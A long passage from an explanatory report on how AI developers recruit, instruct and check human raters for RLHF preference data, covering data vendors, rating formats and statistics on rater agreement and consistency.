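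Starting with the most prolific workers was efficient, because checking 20 people covered most of the data. It also gave a few fast workers a large influence on the model, which fits poorly with the researchers' stated hope of using the "wisdom of the crowd". The mathematical basis for that hope is Condorcet's jury theorem. If raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. But in Anthropic's task, the person who held a conversation also chose between the replies, so each comparison normally had only one rater. The select raters also discussed difficult cases with the researchers in a shared chat channel. Coyne classes Anthropic's approach as evidence and points out that such discussion mixes the researchers' judgement into the raters', though it may have been necessary in practice.

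Bai and colleagues did not directly test their guess that good writers make good judges, and one of their results counts against it. They had raters review each other's conversations and considered using performance as a reviewer to identify good conversation partners. But when they spot-checked the conversations themselves, they found that raters who did well as reviewers did not reliably write well. The measure was noisy, however. Reviewers often agreed less with raters who discussed difficult topics, because the choice between replies was harder, so selecting raters by agreement could have removed some of the people Anthropic most wanted to keep.

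### Who the raters were

Both companies surveyed their raters anonymously. The table combines some of the categories they reported.

| | InstructGPT raters | Anthropic select raters | Anthropic general raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who responded | 19 | 28 | 115 |
| Women | 44% | 46% | 52% |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| University degree | 89% | 71% | 64% |

Only about half of the InstructGPT raters responded to the demographic survey, so its figures are rough. Of those who responded, 22% were Filipino (four people), 22% Bangladeshi (four) and 17% American (three). Anthropic's general MTurk raters lived in the United States but were not representative of its population. Only one of the 115 identified as Hispanic, compared with about a fifth of Americans.

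These differences can affect what a model learns, and they rule out some of Coyne's roles. Neither company had a group with authority as a sample of the public, and neither said that it did. Recruiting such a group from the same websites would be difficult. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), nearly half of MTurk workers reported lying in answer to demographic questions. A developer who used such answers to fill quotas could mistake an unrepresentative sample for a representative one.

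A good record on a platform doesn't guarantee careful work either. *Whose Preferences?* (2024), a study of judgements about fairness, accepted only MTurk workers who had completed at least 5,000 tasks with an acceptance rate of 95% or more. Of the first 500 responses, 140 were usable. An additional filter raised the usable share to 65%. Data from Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants, was better from the start, although the required record there was 1,000 tasks and a 97% acceptance rate.

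### Buying ratings from a vendor

A developer can recruit its own raters or pay a data vendor to supply them. Lambert, describing the process from the buyer's side, says vendors can organise only a limited number of people, so they favour customers with large budgets or influential brands. Vendors often offer well-placed teams a discount on the first batches of data, while a newcomer may struggle to get data quickly.

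After signing a contract, the buyer and the vendor agree on detailed instructions, including priorities and difficult cases. Vendors schedule their workforces weeks or months ahead, and buyers have to reserve raters for subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, weeks in advance. Delivery typically lasts six weeks, with a new batch each week. The two sides use the first weeks for calibration, narrowing down what they want and how to collect it. Buyers expect to discard more of these early batches than of later ones for poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, they hope to see the data improving their model.

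Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract of this kind at about $500,000, and larger ones vary widely. Discarded data raises the effective price. A buyer who received six equal batches and threw away half of each of the first two would pay 20% more per usable comparison than the contract implied.

Timing is the other main risk. Comparisons lose value as the model changes, so a buyer whose training system isn't ready can't just store the data for later. The buyer may not be able to postpone collection either, because the vendor has already assigned its workers. In the final weeks, a first-time buyer may still be paying to compare answers from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks buyers have probably spent millions of dollars on datasets that never contributed to a final model.

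Vendors cause some of the problems. Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which vendors failed to deliver the agreed data until the buyer threatened legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid the buyer from releasing the results openly. Some vendors have even advertised customers they had never worked with.

Using a vendor also separates the developer from the raters. Ouyang and colleagues saw how each candidate had done on each test, and Bai and colleagues read individual workers' conversations. By contrast, a developer that leaves recruitment to a vendor has to influence the work through the instructions and by rejecting bad data.

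### The vendors and their clients

Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, has the most detailed public figures of any vendor. It started as a recruitment service for software engineers and changed course when AI developers began asking it to find professionals who could produce training data. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, based on financial documents, that its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of this came from companies that make foundation models.

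According to a digest of that report by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026), Mercor's major clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the company pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be roughly $400 million for the half-year. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Riley, 2026).

Meta was also a Mercor client until a security breach, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Zhidongxi dates the attack to March 2026 and reports that Meta had not resumed work with the company by July. Mercor now wants customers in Asia, including Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

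Its competitors include Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI. Scale's clients have included OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Surge had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024 and has worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It recruits many of its raters through a subsidiary called DataAnnotation. Rival developers have often hired the same few companies, so some of the same people may have rated competing models.

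These revenues are a poor guide to how much companies spend on comparisons, because vendors also sell example answers, test questions and written grading criteria. Mercor expanded into simulated software environments, where a model can practise tasks with less human feedback, when it bought Deeptune.

### From crowdworkers to professionals

Ouyang and colleagues generally told the raters for InstructGPT to skip items that required expertise they lacked. This rule is reasonable when most requests are for stories, ideas or simple facts. But it leaves out ratings that a developer needs if it wants its model to do the work of a lawyer or a doctor.

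Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation published by The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 people who produce training data. Dzieza reports that the industry had begun to worry that chatbots trained on general ratings sounded intelligent but were still too unreliable for much real work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers paid professionals to define good work in their fields.

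The change was well under way when Mercor's chief executive announced that the company had reached $100 million in annualised revenue, which projects current income over a full year. Palazzolo's *The Valuation Puzzle of Post-Training AI Startups* described its contractors at the time as often experts in subjects such as software engineering, law and medicine, who rated a model's answers or taught it a better approach. By June 2026 annualised revenue was $2 billion, according to Zhidongxi. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* reported that Mercor was placing tens of thousands of experts in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Specialists can be paid $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

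The vendors' own numbers are harder to interpret. Mercor told Dzieza that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Scale claims to have more than 700,000 people with college degrees, master's degrees or doctorates, a category broad enough to include most of the InstructGPT raters. Vendors also have a commercial interest in the idea that expertise is scarce. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable, but Foody runs Mercor, which sells access to that knowledge.

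"Expert" can also mean many things. Dzieza found advertisements for chefs, archivists, private detectives, wildlife conservation scientists and a specialist in the humour of young North American teenagers. One worker, whom Dzieza calls Katya, had left journalism for marketing. She got her job after a video interview with an AI system that asked specific questions about her CV. Her first project was to write example requests, ideal answers and grading criteria. On the next, she judged whether chatbots had followed instructions and used a suitable tone in conversations with people who seemed to be practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam. A background in writing may help with judging chatbots, but the work closely resembles what general crowdworkers did in 2022.

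There are good reasons to expect experts to do better on questions of fact in their own fields. Strong evidence would come from having experts and general raters judge the same answers, training a model on each set of judgements, and comparing the results. Two recent studies touch on the issue without making this comparison:

- For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), researchers recruited people with a software background through Prolific and accepted only those who passed every screening question. The 73 who gave the final ratings compared pairs of programs that solved the same problem but differed in some matter of style, such as the number of comments. The study compared these experts with language models and not with less qualified people.
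- *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested ways of labelling comparisons. People working without AI tools reached an agreement rate of 81% on objective tasks, compared with 87% when people curated a language model's judgements. On other tasks the gap was only one percentage point. The researchers note that human raters may lack expertise in every kind of mathematics or coding problem, but they tested the effect of AI assistance and not of qualifications.

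The Skywork result suggests that, on checkable questions, giving other raters better tools might provide some of what developers want from experts for less money. It doesn't show how well experts would have done with the same tools.

Vendors sell verified human judgement, so AI tools also create a problem for them. They forbid raters to use chatbots, but a retail specialist told Dzieza that she turned to Copilot and ChatGPT after her time limit for each task fell from 8 hours to 3.5. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI. Checking raters' credentials at the start can't prevent this, so a buyer that pays for expertise also has to check their work.

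### What companies no longer publish

In 2022, OpenAI published the criteria and cutoffs it used to screen raters for InstructGPT, much of the instructions it gave them, and a survey of them. Anthropic published a similar amount about its own raters. Lambert now calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent sets of human preferences released for models. Outsiders generally don't know the balance between human and AI judgements for the latest models, so they can't tell how much the choice of human raters still matters to them.

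The raters can do little to fill this gap. In the projects that Dzieza describes, managers use code names and refer to the buyer only as "the client". Workers who find out who the client is aren't allowed to tell anyone, including their colleagues. One Mercor agreement lets them say only that they provide expertise in a certain field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. InstructGPT's raters knew whose judgement they were applying and could ask the researchers about unclear cases. A rater who doesn't know the client or the purpose of the project has to rely much more on the written instructions.

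## Writing the instructions and the question

Raters work from written instructions and the question on the screen, and both affect what their choices mean. If one developer asks which answer is more helpful and another asks which is safer, the same rater may choose a different answer from the same pair. The training data doesn't show which question the rater was answering.

### How much to spell out

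OpenAI wrote detailed rules for InstructGPT's raters, while Anthropic let its raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Written rules let a developer settle a difficult case once for all raters, but they cover only the cases the developer anticipated. Raters using their own judgment may handle the other cases, but the developer then can't be sure which meaning of "helpful" their ratings reflect. Neither company tested the two approaches against each other.

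Rules matter more when a project has too many raters to discuss hard cases with the researchers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset for which two vendors supplied more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. The guidelines list requests to skip, such as those for medical or legal advice, and define five qualities to score. Overall helpfulness counts most in choosing between answers, then correctness, then clarity. Length and complexity normally count only when the answers tie on everything else.

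In one example from the guidelines, raters compare two answers to the question of who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer is that Spain won on 13 July in Munich, and the other is that England won on 14 July in Berlin. Spain won on 14 July in Berlin, so the Spain answer has two mistakes and the England answer has one. Raters must still prefer the Spain answer because it gets the main point right. Without this rule, a careful rater who counted errors could choose the England answer.

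Instructions can also make a reward model less suited to what a developer needs. NVIDIA asked its programming raters to consider whether code was correct, had enough comments and followed an established style. A reward model trained only on their judgements was right on 55% of the coding pairs in JudgeBench, a benchmark on which only correctness matters. Guessing would get 50%, and a model trained on all of NVIDIA's English-language ratings got 67%. Wang and colleagues suspect the emphasis on style was responsible, and suggest combining such ratings with data about correctness.

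### Better data or stricter conformity

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *BEAVERTAILS* that they rewrote their criteria after rejecting every batch from the first two weeks. They were building a safety dataset from provocative questions and a small language model's answers, with about 70 full-time raters hired by a vendor. At first, each rater decided in a single pass whether an answer was safe and ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters and researchers disagreed about whether a false answer counts as harmful, and about how a chatbot should handle subjects such as gun control.

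Raters worked in two stages. They first checked each question and answer against 14 kinds of harm, including privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime, and labelled the answer safe only if none applied. They then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, always placing safe answers above unsafe ones in the harmlessness ranking. They were instructed to disregard law and morality when judging helpfulness, so a detailed method for making methamphetamine counted as both helpful and extremely harmful.

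Over two months, agreement in quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Ji and colleagues credit the two-stage task with an increase of about 15%. The vendor was also training its raters and taking their questions to the researchers almost daily, so the new criteria may not explain the whole rise.

These percentages measure agreement with the researchers, who checked at least 10% of each batch and required 90% agreement to accept it. This gave the vendor a strong reason to teach raters to predict the researchers' answers. Raters agreed with one another less often. In the larger version of the dataset, they gave the same safety label 82% of the time, but agreed on only 62% of helpfulness comparisons and 61% of harmlessness comparisons.

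Some of the rules raters learned were conventions. Raters were to mark as safe an answer that wrongly said a Ukrainian presidential election took place on 6 January 2021, because the mistake had no bearing on safety, law or morality. Accurate statistics about disadvantaged groups, however, required caution. Another team could reasonably have written either rule differently and trained its raters to agree just as well.

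So the rise shows that raters had learned the researchers' standard, but it is little evidence of whether the standard was good. Teaching them that standard is a success if raters are there to extend the staff's judgement, in Coyne's terms. But if the developer wanted to find out what people consider harmful, the training has removed some of the evidence. Ji and colleagues saw this risk and gave it as one reason for not demanding 100% agreement.

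The better evidence for the new criteria comes from trained models. One model learned from separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness, and another from a single ranking that combined the two. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the first model's answers to the starting model's 86% of the time for helpfulness and 83% for harmlessness. For the second model, the figures were 65% and 69%. But the two models were trained with different algorithms, so the separate rankings may account for only part of the gap.

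### Choices, scores and strengths

Most developers train on choices between answers, partly because they expect people to choose more reliably than they score. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this by collecting judgements of the same answers under several conditions. Their 33 raters, all from a graduate computer science course, judged 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset. In one condition, the raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. In another, they chose the better answer, or neither, and recorded the size of the difference. The same two people judged each pair in both formats, at different times. The researchers asked about "quality" and deliberately left it undefined.

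The two raters agreed on 59% of pairs when they chose directly, and on 54% when the researchers worked out each rater's choice from the scores. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.40 for choices and 0.38 for scores, so the study found no real advantage for choices.

The format affected the verdicts. A rater's direct choice matched the one implied by the same rater's scores on only 60% of pairs, although most mismatches involved a tie in one format rather than a reversal. Only about a quarter of the pairs that provoked strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev also had language models with up to 8 billion parameters label the pairs. The models mostly agreed with one another, and the pairs they disagreed on were different from the ones that divided the human raters. Very few pairs were difficult under every condition, so the researchers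 attribute most disagreement to the format and the choice of rater rather than to the pairs themselves.

They also conclude that choices and scores may measure different things. This is uncertain because nobody did the same task twice, so some of the 40% of mismatches may come from raters who would have changed their minds even if the format had stayed the same. With two people per pair, a strong disagreement can also easily occur by chance.

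*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared the formats by training reward models on data from each. Raters scored two answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, then marked one as slightly better, better or much better. The researchers tested the reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs of answers with an accepted winner.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
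|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Choices, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, using strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores first, then choices with strength | 93.7 |

The gaps are small, and the researchers picked the best saved version of each model using the same benchmark. They concluded that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the raters recorded. Asking raters for choices worked better than converting their scores into choices afterwards. A model already trained on helpfulness scores reached 93.7 after further training on the raters' own choices, but 92.9 with converted scores.

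The researchers think choosing between two answers helped because it captures differences too fine for a five-point scale. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. But the guidelines told raters to pick the shorter answer if they considered the two equal. Raters who all follow that rule will agree, and the data will show a slight, consistent preference even though none of them had one.

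NVIDIA left out a tie option to make raters look more closely at small differences. Some raters still wrote that the answers were equal, and in 22% of cases the raters' choices averaged roughly zero. The researchers excluded those pairs from training, much as OpenAI had dropped ties.

How strongly raters prefer an answer is harder to compare between groups than which answer they prefer. In the HelpSteer3 data, raters from Scale AI often marked an answer as clearly better, while raters from Translated, the vendor for languages other than English, gave more hesitant judgements. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its raters to judge more strongly, or that Translated's prompts were easier and the answers closer in quality. If the difference comes from training, a developer that gives extra weight to strong preferences will also give extra weight to Scale's style of rating.

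### One pair in three formats

Suppose four raters judge the two football answers, and the fourth ignores the guideline and counts errors. The judgements below are invented. NVIDIA's method combines the scores and strengths by averaging the three most similar judgements, and a majority vote decides the plain choices.

| Question | What the four raters enter | What remains for training |
|---|---|---|
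| Which answer is better? | Spain, Spain, Spain, England | Spain beat England |
| How good is each answer, from 1 to 5? | Spain: 3, 3, 3, 2. England: 1, 1, 1, 3 | Spain 3, England 1 |
| Which is better, and by how much? | Spain better, Spain better, Spain much better, England slightly better | Spain better |

The plain choice omits the size of the difference and the fact that the winning answer contained false statements, which the score of 3 at least suggests. The strength scale records the size of the difference but not how good the answers were, so answers worth 5 and 3 could produce the same entry as answers worth 3 and 1. None of the formats gives the reward model the information that the date and city were the problem, or that one rater disagreed. A developer who paid for one rater per pair, as OpenAI usually did, would have had a one-in-four chance of recording England as the winner.

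The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would then discard the strength as well. Wang and colleagues kept it by multiplying the loss by a number m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If m is 2 and the reward model already scores the Spain answer 1 point higher, the ordinary loss is 0.31 and theirs is 0.63. Meta's method instead subtracts m from the gap between the scores. This gives a loss of 1.31 in the same example, so training pushes strongly to widen the gap even though the reward model already ranks the pair correctly. Meta had found its method somewhat useful, but in NVIDIA's test from the same starting model it scored 91.5, no better than ignoring strength.

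Discarding the fourth rater also makes the data look more consistent. NVIDIA's raw judgements had a weighted kappa of 0.489, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Without any rater changing a judgement, it rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept the three closest judgements and removed pairs on which even those were far apart. Removing the pairs that averaged zero raised it to 0.878. The filtering seemed to help, since a reward model trained without the first two steps scored 92.3 on RewardBench, compared with 93.7. But every pair in that benchmark has one accepted winner, so it can't measure whether a model has learned where reasonable people disagree.

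A forced choice works worst when both answers are useless. In another example from NVIDIA's guidelines, the question is what time it is in Singapore when it is 1pm in San Francisco. The two answers are 8pm and 10pm, but the correct time is 4am or 5am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. NVIDIA let raters mark such pairs as having no valid answer, and for HelpSteer3 it removed any pair that at least one rater marked this way.

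### Reasons and marked faults

Asking raters to explain their choices in writing may recover information that the choices alone leave out. For HelpSteer2, raters wrote explanations averaging about 480 characters. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write such an explanation before picking a winner, and it scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a similar model trained only to name the winner scored 90.0. The researchers caution that their dataset was small, at about 6,600 tasks, and that they gave raters little guidance on how to write the explanations. For HelpSteer3, they limited reasons to one or two sentences with a fixed opening.

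Raters' written reasons may be more useful for checking whether they understood the task. A language model classified 61% of the HelpSteer2 explanations as discussing correctness and only 6% as mentioning stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humour. The researchers took this as a sign that their instructions to focus on substance had worked. This is weak evidence, because raters swayed by a friendly tone may not notice its effect, and those who do notice have a reason not to mention it, since they were told to focus on substance.

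Raters can also mark specific faults. The HelpSteer3 form had checkboxes for problems such as incorrect information, repetition and unjustified refusal. On the football pair, a rater would tick "incorrect information" for both answers, but the box doesn't show where the mistake is. Some researchers have collected feedback on individual passages or tokens. Lambert says this feedback provides a richer signal but requires more complicated data collection and has been studied less than comparisons.

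### Judging a conversation

In a chat interface, the developer also has to decide whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the reply. The writer knows what the request meant, while a separate judge may have to guess. But the writer may favour a reply that agrees with them. Lambert traces this concern to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and lists it as an open question. Using a separate judge is difficult in a live conversation, because someone has to choose a reply before the next message.

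Developers usually collect a preference only on the last reply in a conversation, though some ask raters for one at every turn and continue with the chosen reply. The second method yields several comparisons per conversation, but Lambert warns that splitting a conversation into many training examples can bias the data. For instance, long conversations could have far more influence than short ones.

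NVIDIA asked raters to judge only the last reply in a conversation. It took the earlier user messages from people's conversations with ChatGPT but replaced ChatGPT's replies with those of other models, so a user's follow-up could refer to something that no longer appeared. The researchers read about a hundred of these conversations and found the problem rare. Their guidelines told raters to judge how well the last reply handled any nonsense before it. Raters could also assume that the conversation would continue, so they could prefer a clarifying question to a poor attempt at an answer.

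The layout can affect judgements too. HelpSteer2's raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have supplied the second answer more often, or raters may have favoured what they had just read. Dsouza and Kovatchev could test for an effect of position because their raters had also scored each answer separately. The answers shown first won more often, but they also had higher individual scores, which suggests that they won because of quality rather than position. Lambert adds that people may think a reasoning model less intelligent if it replies too quickly. He calls interface design more of an art than a science because few researchers have studied the effects of small changes.

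### Answers from the current model

The answers that raters compare matter as much as the question. If a model already answers correctly that Spain won, it learns little from a comparison between a Spain answer and an England answer. It would learn more from a comparison between two Spain answers when only one has the right date. This is the main argument for on-policy data. Models tend to answer in different ways, and Lambert explains that ratings of a closely related model's answers are more reliable in the areas that training will change. Anthropic's comparison of older and newer data also suggested this.

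Ratings of other models' answers can still be useful. The HelpSteer3 answers came from 17 models, none of them from Meta's Llama family, but Wang and colleagues used the ratings to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests with GPT-4 as judge, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. The researchers did not collect ratings of Llama's own answers for comparison, so it is unclear how much more this on-policy data would have helped.

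A reward model can partly make up for old ratings by scoring the new answers that the policy generates during training. Wang and colleagues used the HelpSteer2 data to compare this approach with DPO, which learned directly from the fixed pairs. The starting model scored 55.7 on Arena Hard, and the best DPO version scored 52.9. PPO and REINFORCE, which used the reward model on fresh answers, reached 58.6 and 85.0. Both used the same human judgements and reward model, so the large gap between them comes from the training method, not from fresher data.

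## Checking whether raters agree with each other and with themselves

Developers can rarely check a rating against an answer key, because they mostly pay for ratings where no key exists. They can instead ask a second person to judge the same item, or ask the same person again later. Both checks give the percentage of judgements that match, which means little unless developers know how often the judgements would have matched by chance.

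### Agreement rate and kappa

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two people give the same judgement. Two people who click at random will agree half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each answer. A kappa of 0 means the raters agreed no more often than expected by chance, and a kappa of 1 means they always agreed.

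Suppose two raters compare pairs of answers, and each picks the first answer half the time. By chance, both would pick the first on 25% of pairs and both the second on another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. If they actually agree on 73% of pairs, they exceed chance by 23 percentage points out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.23 / 0.50 = 0.46.

Suppose two raters label answers as harmful or harmless, and each calls 90% of them harmless. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If they agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.03 / 0.18 = 0.17. Out of 200 answers, each rater labels 20 harmful, but only 5 answers get that label from both, and chance alone would produce 2. A developer who wants to catch harmful answers learns more from those 5 shared labels than from the 85% agreement.

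Kappa can also mislead, because it can fall when harmful answers become rarer, even if raters agree just as often. The same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if each rater called half the answers harmful. Anyone judging a collection should ask for the raw counts as well as the percentage agreement or kappa.

### The published figures

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found most major RLHF papers leave statistics on rater agreement out of their methods sections. The table lists the best-known exceptions. Its last column is based on the assumption that raters who guess would choose each option equally often.

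| Project | Who was compared | Options | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, happy text | Researcher and rater | 4 | 38% (or 44%) | 0.17 (or 0.25) |
| | Two researchers | 4 | 62% | 0.49 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Researcher and rater | 4 | 46% (or 38%) | 0.28 (or 0.17) |
| | Two researchers | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researcher and rater | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
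| | Two researchers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT | Two raters who supplied training data | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | Two held-out raters | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic's chatbot | Researcher and rater | 2 | About 63% | 0.26 |

The alternatives in brackets are there because the 2019 paper is inconsistent. Its main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates at which researchers agreed with raters. A table in its appendix lists those figures as the rates at which raters agreed with each other, and gives 44% and 38% for agreement between researchers and raters. In both versions, raters agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with each other.

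Much of the apparent gap between the first two projects comes from the difference in the number of options. After correcting for chance, researchers agreed with one another about equally well in both, at 0.46 to 0.49. The large improvement was in agreement between researchers and raters. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters but also kept only those who passed a threshold for agreement, so some of the gain came from selection.

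Agreement also depends on how difficult the comparisons are. The 77% comes from comparisons between two summaries by the same early model, chosen because the researchers had judged most of those themselves. Across the whole training set, estimated agreement was 73%, ranging from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Stiennon and colleagues also excluded any comparison on which either person had no preference, which removes some of the hardest comparisons. The rates for raters and researchers have margins of error of 2 and 4 points, respectively, so the table is not evidence that raters understood the task better than the researchers did.

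Ranking the four projects by these percentages would mean very little. Anthropic's figure is low partly because the company had not selected its raters for agreement. It also comes from only about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were harder than usual because their reward model scored several points lower on them than on the full test set. The InstructGPT figures measure how often raters agreed with one another, which they could do even if they all departed from what OpenAI wanted.

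### Whether more votes help

Condorcet's jury theorem suggests that a developer should get more accurate judgments by asking three raters and taking the majority answer. If each rater is right 72% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 37% of the time and exactly two are right 44% of the time, so the majority is right 81% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues tested this on the comparisons that enough raters had judged. A single rater matched the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common choice among three raters matched them 77% of the time. This is a gain of 5 percentage points, compared with the 9 that the simple calculation predicts.

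One possible reason is that the raters made the same mistakes. Another is that the calculation treats the researchers as always right, although they agreed with one another only 73% of the time. For a rough estimate of how much this matters, suppose one summary in each pair is truly better and researchers make mistakes independently. To agree 73% of the time, each researcher must pick the better summary about 84% of the time, so even a flawless rater would match a researcher on only about 84% of pairs. A rater who matches researchers 72% of the time would be right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three such raters would be right about 92% of the time. That majority would match a researcher on about 78% of pairs, close to the observed 77%.

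The researchers' own disagreement is therefore enough to explain the shortfall. The model is crude because it treats all pairs as equally hard and uses the 73% figure from a different set of comparisons. It also can't reveal errors that raters and researchers share.

Majority votes cancel out quirks peculiar to one rater, but they don't correct such shared errors and may make them worse. In the 2019 summarisation project, majorities of three raters still preferred copied text to human summaries. If every rater has a 60% chance of choosing the copy, a majority of three will choose it 65% of the time and a majority of eleven 75% of the time.

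Discussion raised agreement much more than voting did. When researchers on the second summarisation project discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some had presumably overlooked something a colleague pointed out, but people also give way to confident colleagues, and we can't tell from the figure how much each contributed. Judgements made after a discussion also no longer count as independent votes.

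Collecting three votes per comparison triples the cost of each one, so a fixed budget covers only a third as many comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues usually paid for one vote per comparison and drew 10–20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool to measure agreement. Training a reward model on many people's choices already combines their judgments, which partly serves the purpose of a vote. Anthropic's largest reward model matched the choices of the company's researchers slightly more often than the raters who supplied its training data did.

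Extra votes are easier to justify for test items, where one wrong label distorts every later comparison between models. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about whether AI agents leak sensitive information, has at least two judgements for each training item and three for each test item, with more added when there was no clear majority.

### Asking the same rater twice

Raters may disagree because they waver or because they hold firm but different views, and the agreement rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Test-retest consistency, which is how often a rater gives the same judgement when shown the same item again, can help. If raters contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, most of their disagreement is noise, but if they match themselves 95% of the time and each other only 72%, most of it reflects firm differences in their views.

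Few RLHF datasets allow a test of whether raters agree with themselves, because the same person rarely sees an item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues approximated this test with two datasets. In PRISM, people had scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people had scored how harmful requests were, also out of 100. They used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted scores that differed by 15 points or more as inconsistent. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of these pairs and the median PluriHarms rater on 37%, so the problem was not confined to a few careless people.

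The overall inconsistency rate for PRISM is less certain. The main results give 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, or 20%. A robustness check in the appendix, with the same similarity threshold, gives 24,138 out of 43,933, or 55%.

The researchers then narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 in which one rater had scored an identical reply to an identical prompt from the same model. The scores differed by 35 points on average. They sorted these cases into four categories:

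| Category | Cases | Example | One rater's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No underlying preference | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Fault in the measurement | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

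The same person could find the Kanye West answer balanced one day and evasive the next. The rater who gave 47 to a reply that only repeated the prompt probably hadn't read it properly. The researchers could think of no preference that would explain scores of both 10 and 100 for the greeting.

These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected all 44 for their inconsistency. The categories also reflect the researchers' interpretations. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges fell into the first category, in part because one of the criteria for that category was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content.

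Some of the changes may also have causes other than inconsistent raters. The matched cases shared the same prompt, reply and model, but not necessarily the same earlier conversation, and a polite acknowledgement can suit one conversation better than another. PRISM also opened conversations with replies from up to four models, so a greeting's score may depend on the replies shown beside it. Finally, the raters gave scores, while most reward models learn from choices. Someone who scores an answer 87 one day and 54 the next might still prefer it to the same alternative both times.

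### The same request in different words

For PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues examined seven pairs of similar requests. They considered three of the pairs equivalent in meaning, and 17% of ratings on these differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same rater gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

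A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and the raters may not have seen the two versions of the reactor request that way, since as a group they scored the first 15 points higher. A pair about reverse-engineering an app is better evidence of inconsistency. Its two versions averaged 48 and 49, but 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart.

In the other four pairs, one request was meant to be clearly worse, such as a more graphic description of children abusing a cat. Raters scored the worse request at least 15 points lower 8% of the time.

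### Harm verdicts that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. They used a different measure of inconsistency. Language models sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, the researchers divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores varied about as much within the theme as in the random sets.

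Raters whose inconsistency was below the median gave harm scores 13 points higher, on average, than those above it. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Random error alone should not make raters more lenient, so the researchers concluded that averaging all raters together biases the result towards permissiveness.

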